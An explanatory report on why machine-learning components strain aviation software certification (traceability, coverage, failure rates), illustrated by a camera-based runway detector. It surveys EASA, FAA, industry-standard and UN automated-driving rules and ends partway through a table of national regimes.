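# Certifying machine-learning components in aircraft, road vehicles, trains and ships

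## Why machine learning does not fit existing transport certification

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules. For an airliner, the authority examines the design and issues a type certificate, and the manufacturer may then build aircraft to that design. Europe requires type approval for cars, which means that an authority, or a body it appoints, must approve a design before the manufacturer may sell it. The United States uses self-certification for cars. The manufacturer declares that its product complies, and the authority checks and enforces afterwards. People often use "certification" loosely to mean any of these.

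Whatever legal form approval takes, someone has to show that safety-critical equipment follows from written requirements and that dangerous failures are very rare. A machine-learning (ML) component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from data, such as a neural network that has learned from thousands of labelled pictures to find a runway in a camera image. Established approval methods depend on engineers having written down the rules a component follows, but no engineer wrote the rules this network uses to tell a runway from a motorway. The conflict is easiest to see in aviation because its approval methods are the most explicit. Standards for road vehicles and railways also grade components by hazard and require more evidence for higher grades.

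### How authorities approve conventional airborne software

Engineers first assess how bad a failure would be. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for large aeroplanes, sorts failures into five classes. Each class has a probability limit and, for software, an assurance level from A to E that determines how much evidence the component needs.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level |
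|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in 1,000,000,000 or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10,000,000 or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | about 1 in 100,000 or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; a little more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 or less | D |
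| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The one-in-a-billion target comes from the Concorde programme. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. That set a limit of one per ten million hours for all systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total proved impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft built to it and to the accompanying qualitative rules have had an acceptable record in service.

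For hardware, engineers calculate the figure rather than flying a billion hours to check it. If a pump fails about once in 100,000 hours, two independent pumps fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is, and a "single failure" includes any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent.

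Software does not wear out, so a mistake in it is present from the first flight. The FAA's guidance calls this an error, as distinct from a failure. Complex systems have too many possible states to test exhaustively, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation. The work must be more rigorous when an error could have worse effects.

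Two industry documents set out how to do it. The standards body SAE International publishes ARP4754, now in revision B, which covers whole aircraft and systems. Engineers who follow it break each function down into systems and then into individual software or hardware items, and give every item its requirements and assurance level. DO-178C then covers the software items. The American body RTCA publishes it, and the European body EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The FAA's *AC 20-115D* recognises DO-178C and matches its own European counterpart as far as practicable. It describes DO-178C as containing objectives, activities that meet them, and evidence that the developer has met them.

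Traceability is one of the two demands that matter most for machine learning. For example, a developer refines the requirement "warn the crew if the aircraft is below 500 feet with the landing gear up" into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, and a programmer implements them in a few lines with two conditions. A reviewer can then trace any line back to the requirement it implements. If a line has no matching requirement, the software may do something nobody asked for.

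The other demand is coverage. The developer writes tests from the requirements, runs them, and measures how much of the code they exercised. At Level C, every statement must run at least once. Level B also requires every decision to evaluate to both true and false, and Level A also requires each condition to be shown to change the decision's outcome by itself. For the gear warning, three tests satisfy Level A: low with gear up, low with gear down, and high with gear up. Unexercised code points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or an unintended function.

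### A runway detector under the same method

*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a landing system that is a useful example here. A camera in the aircraft's nose points forward during the approach. A neural network draws a box around the runway in the image, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside the box, and the system uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners. This section focuses on the first stage because, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) points out, an error there carries through to the landing guidance.

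The system needs an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which it has to work, such as weather, speed, place and traffic. The idea began with automated cars, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adapted it to describe the ML component as well as the vehicle. The network in the example is also a frozen model, meaning that its weights, the numerical parameters adjusted during training, do not change in operation. If a model keeps learning in operation, its weights continue to change, and it soon differs from the model the authority examined. The FAA calls frozen models "learned" AI and models that keep learning "learning" AI, and it is starting with learned AI. Everything that follows concerns frozen models, which are the easier case.

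Using machine learning does not make the hazard harder to classify, because the class depends on what the aircraft does with the component's output, not on how the component produces it. If the aircraft relies on this system alone to land, a badly wrong position close to the ground could prevent a safe landing, which the FAA's guidance would normally class as catastrophic. If the system only advises two pilots who can see the runway, the class is lower.

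The method first fails at requirements, although part of the specification is ordinary. Cappi and colleagues define an approach cone in which the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the aiming point, within 4 degrees to either side, and on a path between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees steep, with limits on pitch, roll and yaw. The runway must be fully visible and have painted threshold stripes, and the aircraft may be inside the approach cone of only one runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adds requirements for clear daylight and no adverse weather.

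All of this describes where the aircraft is and what the day is like, but not what a runway looks like in an array of pixels. Cappi and colleagues first restate the domain at the level of the image as "the infinite set of all images that could be seen during a landing", which they call unexploitable. They then derive measurable properties, such as where in the frame the runway can appear or what range of brightness a weather condition implies. These properties usefully limit the input, but they do not define "runway" in a way that would let a programmer write code or a reviewer check it, so the labelled images serve as the definition instead.

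Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, trained two runway detectors with the same architecture and settings but different labels. The first detector's training labels marked only runways whose approach cone contained the aircraft, while the second's also marked runways just outside that limit. The first scored 0.97 on the strict task and the second 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both missed runways and false detections lower the score. The second detector reported many runways for which the aircraft was not lined up, but it also found 95 per cent of the borderline runways, compared with a little over half for the first. Neither program contained the rule "report only the runway you are approaching", which the first detector learned from its labels.

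Traceability fails for the same reason. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) treats the trained network as the low-level requirements, since developers can code its arithmetic directly. But a training algorithm set the weights, and people cannot interpret them. Nobody can say which weights serve the requirement about threshold stripes and which reflect something irrelevant that happened to appear with runways in the training images. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), which checks a sign-reading network against each DO-178C objective, finds it practically infeasible even to identify derived requirements. Developers must pass these requirements, which arise during design, to the safety assessment because they may introduce new hazards.

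The difficulty is that there is no way to say in advance which images an object-detection model will get wrong, even though a frozen model will normally draw the same box each time it is given the same image. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025), by three engineers from helicopter and avionics manufacturers, explains that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, but that their logic comes from learned correlations and not from requirements that a person wrote. Some accounts attribute the difficulty to randomness instead. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that a neural network breaks the assumption that the same input gives the same output, which is an overstatement for a frozen model.

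Structural coverage becomes worthless for a typical neural network because the code that runs it consists of loops that multiply and add, with hardly any branches that depend on the input image. The same lines run whether the image shows a runway, a car park or pure noise. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a result in which one randomly picked input reached 100 per cent code coverage. A developer can therefore meet the coverage objective with a single test and learn nothing about whether the detector finds runways.

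Conventional software bugs also depend on the input, and aviation handles them without giving software a failure rate. But a bug violates a written requirement, so a developer who finds it can correct the faulty line. A runway detector will still miss some runways even if it is specified, trained and built without any mistake. The safety assessment must therefore include the probability of these misses when checking the probability target, and that probability depends on which images the aircraft encounters.

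A machine-learning component's error rate can depend heavily on its inputs. Bougacha and colleagues also trained detectors on pictures from five sources, three satellite-image services and two flight simulators. The detector trained only on pictures from the X-Plane simulator did well on new X-Plane pictures and poorly on all the others, although the runways met the same written conditions. No part had worn out, and a second copy of the network would not help as a second pump does, because both copies would make the same mistake on the same picture. Under the FAA's definition, that is a single failure. The scores should not be compared with the one-in-a-billion figure, because they are based on counting boxes in single synthetic images, all in good weather, and a real system would combine many frames with other sensors. They do show that an error rate for such a component means little unless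 the inputs used to measure it are stated.

Developers can avoid some of these problems at Level D, the lowest useful grade in DO-178C. The standard sets no objectives for low-level requirements at that level, and Dmitriev and colleagues show that a frozen network can meet every remaining objective, provided that the developer writes and tests ordinary requirements at the top level. The argument is sound, but it works because Level D requires little of software whose failure would be minor, and a system that guides a landing needs a much higher level.

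### The industry's own statement of the problem

The aerospace industry reached much the same conclusion early. In 2019, SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee with members from manufacturers, authorities and universities. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), the committee's first publication, is a gap analysis (AIR6988 at SAE, ER-022 at EUROCAE). It reviews the standards for airborne and ground-based software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with how developers build ML components, and outlines what a new standard would need. The same committee took on writing that standard, ED-324/ARP6983.

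SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides the committee later prepared for a meeting with the FAA, summarises the gap on one slide. Existing standards assume that engineers work from knowledge, that their designs can be understood by other people, and that source code traces to functional requirements. A machine-learning model is developed from data instead, people cannot directly understand it, and its low-level design does not trace to functional requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues list further concerns from the 2021 document. Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour that the usual checks are poor at finding, and a component whose performance is measured statistically has to work alongside conventional systems designed for definite answers.

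AIR6988 is a statement of experts' concerns and reports no experiments of its own. It carries weight because companies that want to sell ML components agreed that the existing methods are not enough by themselves, and because, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both the FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns. It does not claim that an ML component can never be certified. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

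Other evidence must replace the missing trace from requirement to code, and its collection must continue after approval. Developers specify the ODD and document the data, then test the frozen model and prove what they can about it. In service, a separate runtime monitor checks the component and can trigger a fallback. A human supervisor may back up the monitor. Operators record and report what goes wrong, and independent auditors examine the safety argument. When a correction is approved, developers change the specification, the data or the model, and the process repeats.

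## What aviation authorities require

Neither Europe nor the United States has a general binding rule for ML components in aircraft. Applicants must meet the ordinary airworthiness rules, and the authority decides for each project what further evidence a trained component needs. EASA does this through a special condition and the FAA through issue papers. The other documents are proposals, guidance or drafts. EASA published proposed general European rules for comment in November 2025 and has been extending a guidance paper since 2021. An industry committee was still working on the ED-324/ARP6983 standard in late October 2026.

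### The European special condition

An authority writes a special condition when a product has a new feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA issued one for machine learning, SC-AI-01, on 19 April 2022. The three-page document, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), mainly requires the applicant to show compliance with every applicable objective in Chapter C of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, and to plan the system's development accordingly.

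EASA first published the concept paper in December 2021, after a ten-week public consultation. It is non-binding guidance, but an applicant under SC-AI-01 has to meet its objectives, which fall into four groups. Trustworthiness analysis describes the system and assesses its risks. Learning assurance covers the data, training and testing. Explainability covers what people can understand of the model's behaviour. Safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains because nobody can fully inspect a neural network.

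EASA wrote the condition for CS-23, its code for small aeroplanes, so it does not by itself cover airliners. The condition refers to the first issue of the concept paper, which deals only with systems that assist a human. EASA attached no accepted means of compliance, so applicants have to propose how to show that they meet the condition.

EASA says it wrote the condition because of "recent certification projects" in which it had received a proposal to embed a neural network. It does not name the projects or the applicants, either there or in a summary of its AI work that it gave to a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September (EASA, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot use these documents to check how anyone met the objectives or whether EASA accepted the result.

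### Levels of automation and degrees of hazard

EASA sorts AI systems by how the system and its human user share the work. Its September paper defines four broad levels, from 0 to 3. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flying school FTE Jerez, gives the subdivisions in *Navigating the Runway*, a Halldale article for the aviation training industry. The last column of this table, which is not from EASA, illustrates the levels by applying them to the runway detector.

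| Level | How the user and the system share the work | Possible use of a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | Sorting recorded approach images after the flight |
| 1A | The system gives the user information | Drawing a box around the runway on the pilot's display |
| 1B | The system supports the user's decision | Advising the pilot to break off the approach |
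| 2A | Cooperation: the system acts automatically as the user directs, under the user's oversight | Steering along an approach that the pilot selected |
| 2B | Collaboration: user and system work on a shared task, under the user's oversight | Taking on or handing back parts of the approach as conditions change |
| 3A | The system acts by itself, and a person can override it | Landing while a remote operator can step in |
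| 3B | The system acts by itself, and nobody can override it | Landing with no possibility of human intervention |

The level does not measure how dangerous a failure would be. A detector that only draws a box on a display is at Level 1A whether or not the pilots can see the runway. A misplaced box is a nuisance if they can see the runway, but if they rely on the box in poor visibility, the same error could be much more serious, and the hazard class rises.

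EASA told Halldale that it classifies systems by their level of authority, then adjusts how much assurance they need according to safety impact, as it does for conventional systems. According to mefby, a personal blog, the newest issue of EASA's concept paper requires every applicant to carry out the full trustworthiness analysis, including the safety, security and ethics assessments. The blog says the depth of the other three groups of objectives depends on both the system's level of authority and its criticality.

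*EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides from November 2025 by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, lists ethics objectives on matters such as privacy, unfair bias, loss of skills and users' emotional attachment to a system. Some apply from Level 1 and others only from Level 2.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk AI systems, in Chapter III, Section 2, cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

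The EU AI Act mostly leaves aircraft, road vehicles, trains and marine equipment under their own sector laws. When the EU writes new technical rules for AI safety components under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems into account. Article 108 applies this to aviation by amending Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic law under which EASA works. A company that builds a runway detector will therefore meet the Act's requirements through aviation rules, and will deal with EASA as it does for any other equipment.

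The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These dates matter less for aircraft than for products that the Act regulates directly, because aviation applicants depend on when the aviation rules change.

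EASA has begun to draft those changes. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four parts. EASA first proposes a general framework in response to the Act and writes generic guidance on how to comply with it. It then adapts the rules for the aviation domains that Article 108 covers, and finally those for other domains such as aerodromes. The list of legislation to amend has 17 entries, including initial airworthiness, air traffic control, drones and ground handling.

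### What EASA proposed in November 2025

The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft that EASA published for public comment on 10 November 2025. EASA says it contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. EASA intends the specifications to work for all of aviation, not just aircraft.

120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on a website about drone rules, goes through the main articles. It is a secondary source, so its details deserve less weight than EASA's own statements. According to 120magl, the draft covers Levels 1 and 2 and excludes four kinds of system:

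- systems whose failure could be catastrophic
- systems that go on learning in operation
- hybrid AI with a high safety impact
- AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check

EASA's remarks to Halldale support the first two. It said it was "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and would not permit continuous learning in certified environments. Hybrid AI combines machine learning with logic- or knowledge-based methods, and Waller gives large language models as an example. The exclusion of unchecked tools fits a principle EASA set out in September 2026. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without that check, the developer should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

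Within these limits, the applicant assesses the class and likelihood of each hazard, which together set an assurance level from AL2 to AL6. 120magl describes five hazard classes, from H1, where people could die, to H5, where nothing happens. An automated taxiing system in class H3, for instance, might need AL3. EASA probably left out AL1 on purpose. In the scale that developers already use for air traffic software, AL3 corresponds to the airborne Level C. If EASA has kept that scale, AL1 would correspond to Level A, the level for catastrophic failures, which the draft excludes.

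The cap would exclude a runway detector that guides a landing by itself, but the specifications could cover one that only advises two pilots who can see the runway.

The consultation ran for three months and closed on 10 February 2026. EASA still called the document a proposal in its September paper. When the consultation opened, Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, due in 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each domain. EASA's September list of recent work does not include this second proposal. EASA approves aircraft under the domain rules, so until it adds the framework to them, applicants for an aircraft approval have the special condition and the existing code to work with.

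### Guidance for systems that act alone

The proposal stops at Level 2. For Level 3, EASA has only draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules. The draft also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The comment period closed on 12 August 2026.

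An applicant who followed the draft today would learn what EASA may want later, but would not have a route to approval. Mitchell told Halldale that EASA expects to approve no Level 2 or Level 3A system before 2035, and Level 3B only in 2050. If he is right, it will be about nine years before anyone needs the Level 2 rules in the detailed specifications for an approval.

### The pilots' objection

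The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' associations, objects to part of this scheme. In Halldale's article, it argues that human operators must remain the only decision-making authority and warns against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. In a joint position paper, the ECA and the international pilots' federation (IFALPA) accept that AI can help with decisions, data analysis and safety oversight, provided that humans keep full control and accountability (ECA & IFALPA, 2025).

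In the same article, EASA does not answer the pilots directly but points to human oversight, explainability, and design that lets operators understand a system's limits and intervene safely. The two still disagree about Level 2, where a system takes automatic decisions or actions while a human oversees it. EASA's safeguards control how the system does this, while the pilots would not allow it to make those decisions at all.

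How much this matters in practice depends on what counts as a decision. Autopilots already steer aircraft, and pilots accept them because a pilot chooses what the autopilot should do. A Level 2A system that follows an approach the pilot selected looks similar. The ECA's concern has more force at Level 2B, where the user and the system may shift tasks between them during the flight, because it is harder to say who made a given choice.

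The ECA also calls "black box" systems unsuitable when people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. A strict reading of this would exclude any runway detector built on a large neural network. EASA instead requires the explanation to suit the user and the safety and operational context. A detector could meet that requirement by showing the pilot its confidence level and when it is outside its ODD, even though its inner workings remain opaque. The ECA and EASA both use the word "explainable", but a system that satisfies EASA might not satisfy the ECA.

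The ECA and EASA are closer on safety targets. The ECA wants AI certified to the same standards as any other system, and EASA says that AI cannot lower safety expectations. But AI cannot be certified by the same methods, because traceability and code coverage do not work for a trained network. The ECA's demand makes sense as a demand for equal safety, though evidence of equal safety is hard to find.

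The ECA also wants pilots to give collective consent before anyone uses the operational data they generate, and to share in any lasting commercial benefit. EASA's remarks do not meet this demand. They cover data quality, bias and the handling of personal data, but not payment.

### The American approach

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, after a series of meetings with industry. The roadmap sets out principles and planned work, and creates no new obligations. It starts from the existing regulations, which stay in force and require a designer to show that each system performs its intended function and that any failures have acceptably small effects. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for learned AI, its name for frozen models, because they specify the required result but not the method.

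EASA takes a different view of CS-23, its own code for small aeroplanes. It needed a special condition because the code had nothing adequate on explainability or ethics. The FAA leaves the ethical use of AI outside its roadmap and considers bias only where it affects safety. In the FAA's example, a system that monitors pilots' health works better for some ethnic groups than for others, and the designer would have to show that it works for all pilots. Much of the legal difference between the two authorities therefore comes from what each chooses to regulate, and only part from a disagreement about neural networks.

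They agree on the engineering problem. The FAA accepts that current guidance on software and complex hardware is inadequate for learned AI. One difficulty is failure analysis. Engineers normally list the ways a part can fail and trace the effects of each, but they may be unable to identify in advance how a trained model can fail. The FAA suggests stress testing the component extensively, then testing it further in the complete system and in the aircraft.

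For models that keep learning, the evidence would have to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and says it may need new regulations, for example to require repeated certification.

Until the FAA has general methods, it uses issue papers, in which it and an applicant work out how a particular project will comply. It was already doing this with avionics developers when it wrote the roadmap. The approach lets both sides adapt to the product, but a company cannot know in advance what evidence will be enough, and the FAA concedes that uncertainty about acceptable methods keeps products from the market.

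On conventional aircraft, the FAA suggests starting with functions whose failure would be minor. For small drones, it considers that Level D may be enough even for systems that could cause a loss of control, since few people are at risk. Dmitriev and colleagues showed that a frozen network can already meet every DO-178C objective for Level D, so developers could start without waiting for a new standard.

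Certifying minor functions first will teach the FAA and the industry how to do the work, but it will provide little evidence about rare failures. The limit for a hazardous failure is ten thousand times stricter than the limit for a minor one, so a good record with minor functions cannot show that a component meets the stricter limit. The FAA will need other evidence before it approves components whose failure would be more serious.

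The two authorities also describe automation differently. EASA writes of cooperation and collaboration between humans and AI. The FAA tells its readers to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer, and says that it can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a copilot. The FAA's reason is that people who think of the software as a colleague may forget that its designer is responsible for its performance, and may expect it to fail as a person would. EASA also wants clear human responsibility, so its levels do not contradict the FAA's position, but the FAA's wording is less likely to mislead a pilot.

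More recent American work has not produced a rule. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report published in June 2026, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes, and more research on human interaction and real-time monitoring. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the roadmap cites as its national context. The revocation did not change the airworthiness regulations on which the FAA's method depends.

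### The unfinished industry standard

Both authorities want an industry standard to supply the missing methods. The joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE has been writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, but it is behind schedule. In August 2025 the two organizations told the FAA that they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The group plans to publish worked examples and other supporting material by mid-2027.

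The draft standard that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in 2025 applies only to models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze. It covers nothing above Level C, the level for major failures, or the equivalent grades for air traffic software. Developers still begin with the usual hazard assessment, and if it calls for a higher level, they cannot use the standard. Information security and human factors are out of scope, and separate groups are studying them. A second edition should add reinforcement learning.

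The central idea is the "machine learning constituent", which is one or more models and the data processing they need to run. Engineers assess it as a single unit. For the runway detector, it would include the network, the software that prepares each camera image, and any processing of the boxes the network outputs. Outside this unit, developers still use ARP4754 for the system and DO-178C for ordinary software.

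According to the slides, a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The slides also define safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds, with some errors accepted. These statements are compatible if "correct" means that the model meets its thresholds. Suppose the requirement is to find the runway in at least 99% of images within the ODD. A detector that finds it in 99.5% would be correct, and the system around it would have to cope with the misses. The result depends on whether the test images represent real approaches, which a threshold alone cannot guarantee.

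Once published, the standard will become binding only if authorities recognise it, as the FAA did with DO-178C. The FAA has said it will use suitable industry standards on AI as committees complete them. If 120magl is right that EASA would exclude only catastrophic failures, EASA's proposed specifications could cover functions with hazardous failures for which the standard offers no method.

### Has anyone certified an ML function?

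EASA's first approval of an AI system has taken longer than the agency expected. In *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*, Dubois (2024) reported that EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, expected a framework to be in place for certifying a Level 1 system in 2025. A later article by Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, which was online by March 2026, said the first approvals might come within 12 months. Systems that warn a crew when the aircraft may run off the end of the runway were expected first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

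EASA's paper of September 2026 does not announce either one. It says people are already exploring AI assistance to aircrew, but names no certified product. The paper could have left out an approval of some minor function, but EASA would have had good reason to report a first certification to a conference of aviation authorities. No publicly named neural network therefore shows what EASA or the FAA will accept in an aircraft, at any level of criticality.

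The closest American example is ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance system TCAS. TCAS warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend, using logic that engineers designed around particular scenarios. The FAA says that the latest standards, for ACAS X, replaced this logic with weighted risk models "developed through machine learning". Whether ACAS X counts as machine learning depends on the definition. Its designers did not train a neural network on labelled examples. They used a probabilistic model of how aircraft meet to calculate tables of the best action in each situation. The system's inputs are a short list of measurements, such as altitude and closing speed, and engineers can say exactly what each one means, which they cannot do for the pixels of a runway image.

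## What road-vehicle authorities require

Cars that rely on neural networks already drive on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Road authorities judge the automated driving system (ADS) as a whole. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the entire driving task within an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions the system is designed to operate in. It includes the ML components, the sensors, the computers and the ordinary code.

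Countries have set their own rules for these systems, and CTV News reports that manufacturers feared a vehicle developed for one market could be blocked from others. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185 to bring national rules closer together.

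### Why there are two UN instruments

The two texts cover mostly the same topics. Both exist because governments have signed two treaties on vehicle rules that work differently.

GTR 26 was created under a 1998 treaty whose members include the United States. It is a model for national law, and manufacturers cannot apply for approval under it. According to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), once the forum has established a global regulation, each member should begin its own process for adopting all or part of it. A member that cannot do so tells the forum why. The law firm Sidley adds in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that members may keep or adopt stricter rules. This arrangement suits both countries with type approval and countries with self-certification.

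Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty under which countries recognise each other's type approvals. If Germany approved an automated driving system under the regulation, Japan would accept the approval as long as Japan also applied the regulation. A country can belong to the treaty without issuing type approvals, as Australia does.

The two differ in legal status. The committee for the 1998 treaty established GTR 26 in June, according to a UN secretariat note that the rule-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs lists as *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. GTR 26 binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into law. The committee for the 1958 treaty voted for Regulation 185 at the same session, but that vote did not bring it into force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them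 do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force the same day.

The six months run until the end of January 2027, so in December 2026 Regulation 185 is not in force and no authority can grant an approval under it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) both reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, which does not fit the notice. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, which matches the notice. Even when the regulation takes effect, it will not bind a country that has objected or has said that it will not apply the regulation from that date.

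The committee for the 1958 treaty also adopted 92 amendments to older regulations on matters such as brakes and steering. Many of those regulations were written for vehicles in which a driver uses a steering wheel and pedals, and the amendments clarify how they apply to vehicles without these controls.

### What the UN rules ask of an automated driving system

Gardner (2026), a British lawyer who specialises in automated vehicles, summarises the objective as requiring an automated driving system (ADS) to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and not to create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users.

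The UN rules express neither part of the objective as a number and, unlike the FAA's guidance, set no maximum rate of dangerous failures. One requirement, quoted by Sidley, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The manufacturer has to argue in a safety case that its system meets the requirements, and support the argument with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. It also has to run a safety management system and keep monitoring its vehicles after sale. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the rules rely more on these duties than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*.

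The UN's careful-driver standard is demanding but hard to measure. Accident statistics include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so an ADS could crash less often than the average car and still drive worse than a careful person would. To apply the standard to a particular crash, someone has to decide what a careful driver would have done at that moment. In EU law, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) instead defines unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations within the ODD. An authority could estimate the risk of manual driving from accident records if it had enough of them, but the same vehicle could pass one test and fail the other.

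Regulation 185 covers passenger vehicles (categories M1 to M3), goods vehicles (N1 to N3) and light four-wheelers (L6 and L7), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GTR 26 covers passenger and goods vehicles classed as categories 1 and 2 under its own treaty. Neither instrument restricts the vehicle to a particular service or prescribes a technology. Siddartha Khastgir, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, calls the approach "technology neutral and use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

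The rules cover two kinds of ADS. The first has a fallback user, who need not watch the road while the system drives but must take over when prompted. For example, a car might drive itself on the motorway and return control at the exit. The second has no fallback user and must bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself, as in a robotaxi. These are Levels 3 and 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation. A Level 2 system is not an ADS because a human has to supervise it the whole time.

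### Where the machine learning goes

A robotaxi might use a neural network to find pedestrians in its camera images. Under the draft aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983, such a network would be assessed as a separate unit. Regulation 185 instead leads to a single approval for the automated driving system (ADS), and nobody certifies the network itself, though evidence about it can support the safety case.

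Testing the whole vehicle makes sense because a pedestrian's safety depends on whether the car stops, which a score for the network alone doesn't measure. If the network misses a pedestrian in one image, it may detect them in the next, or the car's radar may detect them. The weakness is that a good result for the vehicle gives little indication of why it did well. If the network detects pedestrians poorly at dusk but the radar detects the ones it misses on every test drive, the vehicle passes, and the fault stays hidden until the radar misses someone too.

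Regulators still have to decide how to treat a retrained network. A UN working paper on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, says that regulated safety systems use frozen models. It treats a retrained model as a new version, which the manufacturer must verify and validate again, have reassessed, and release under the UN rules for software updates.

Some developers now build "end-to-end" systems, in which a single model does everything from reading camera images to deciding how to drive. Separating the ML component from the ADS makes little sense for such a car, because the model does nearly all the driving. In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider whether these systems need their own rules. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs describes, Japan raised concerns that people can see little of how the model decides, that its behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that investigators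 may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the problems first, then discussing possible requirements, then amending the text. The group is planning its next phase of work for 2026 to 2028, so a car with an end-to-end model will probably face the same general rules as any other car for some time.

### Four national and regional regimes

Most of the legal power over automated vehicles remains with national authorities and the EU.

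| | Who decides | On what evidence | When | Supervised driver assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | A national type-approval authority; each member state controls use on its roads | Manufacturer's documents, safety management assessment, tests | Before sale | Separate type approval under UN Regulation No. 171 |
| United States | The manufacturer declares compliance; NHTSA enforces; some states issue permits | Federal standards for the vehicle, none for how an ADS drives; states set their own conditions | Federal action mostly after sale; state permits before operation | Self-certification, with no automated-vehicle permit in California |
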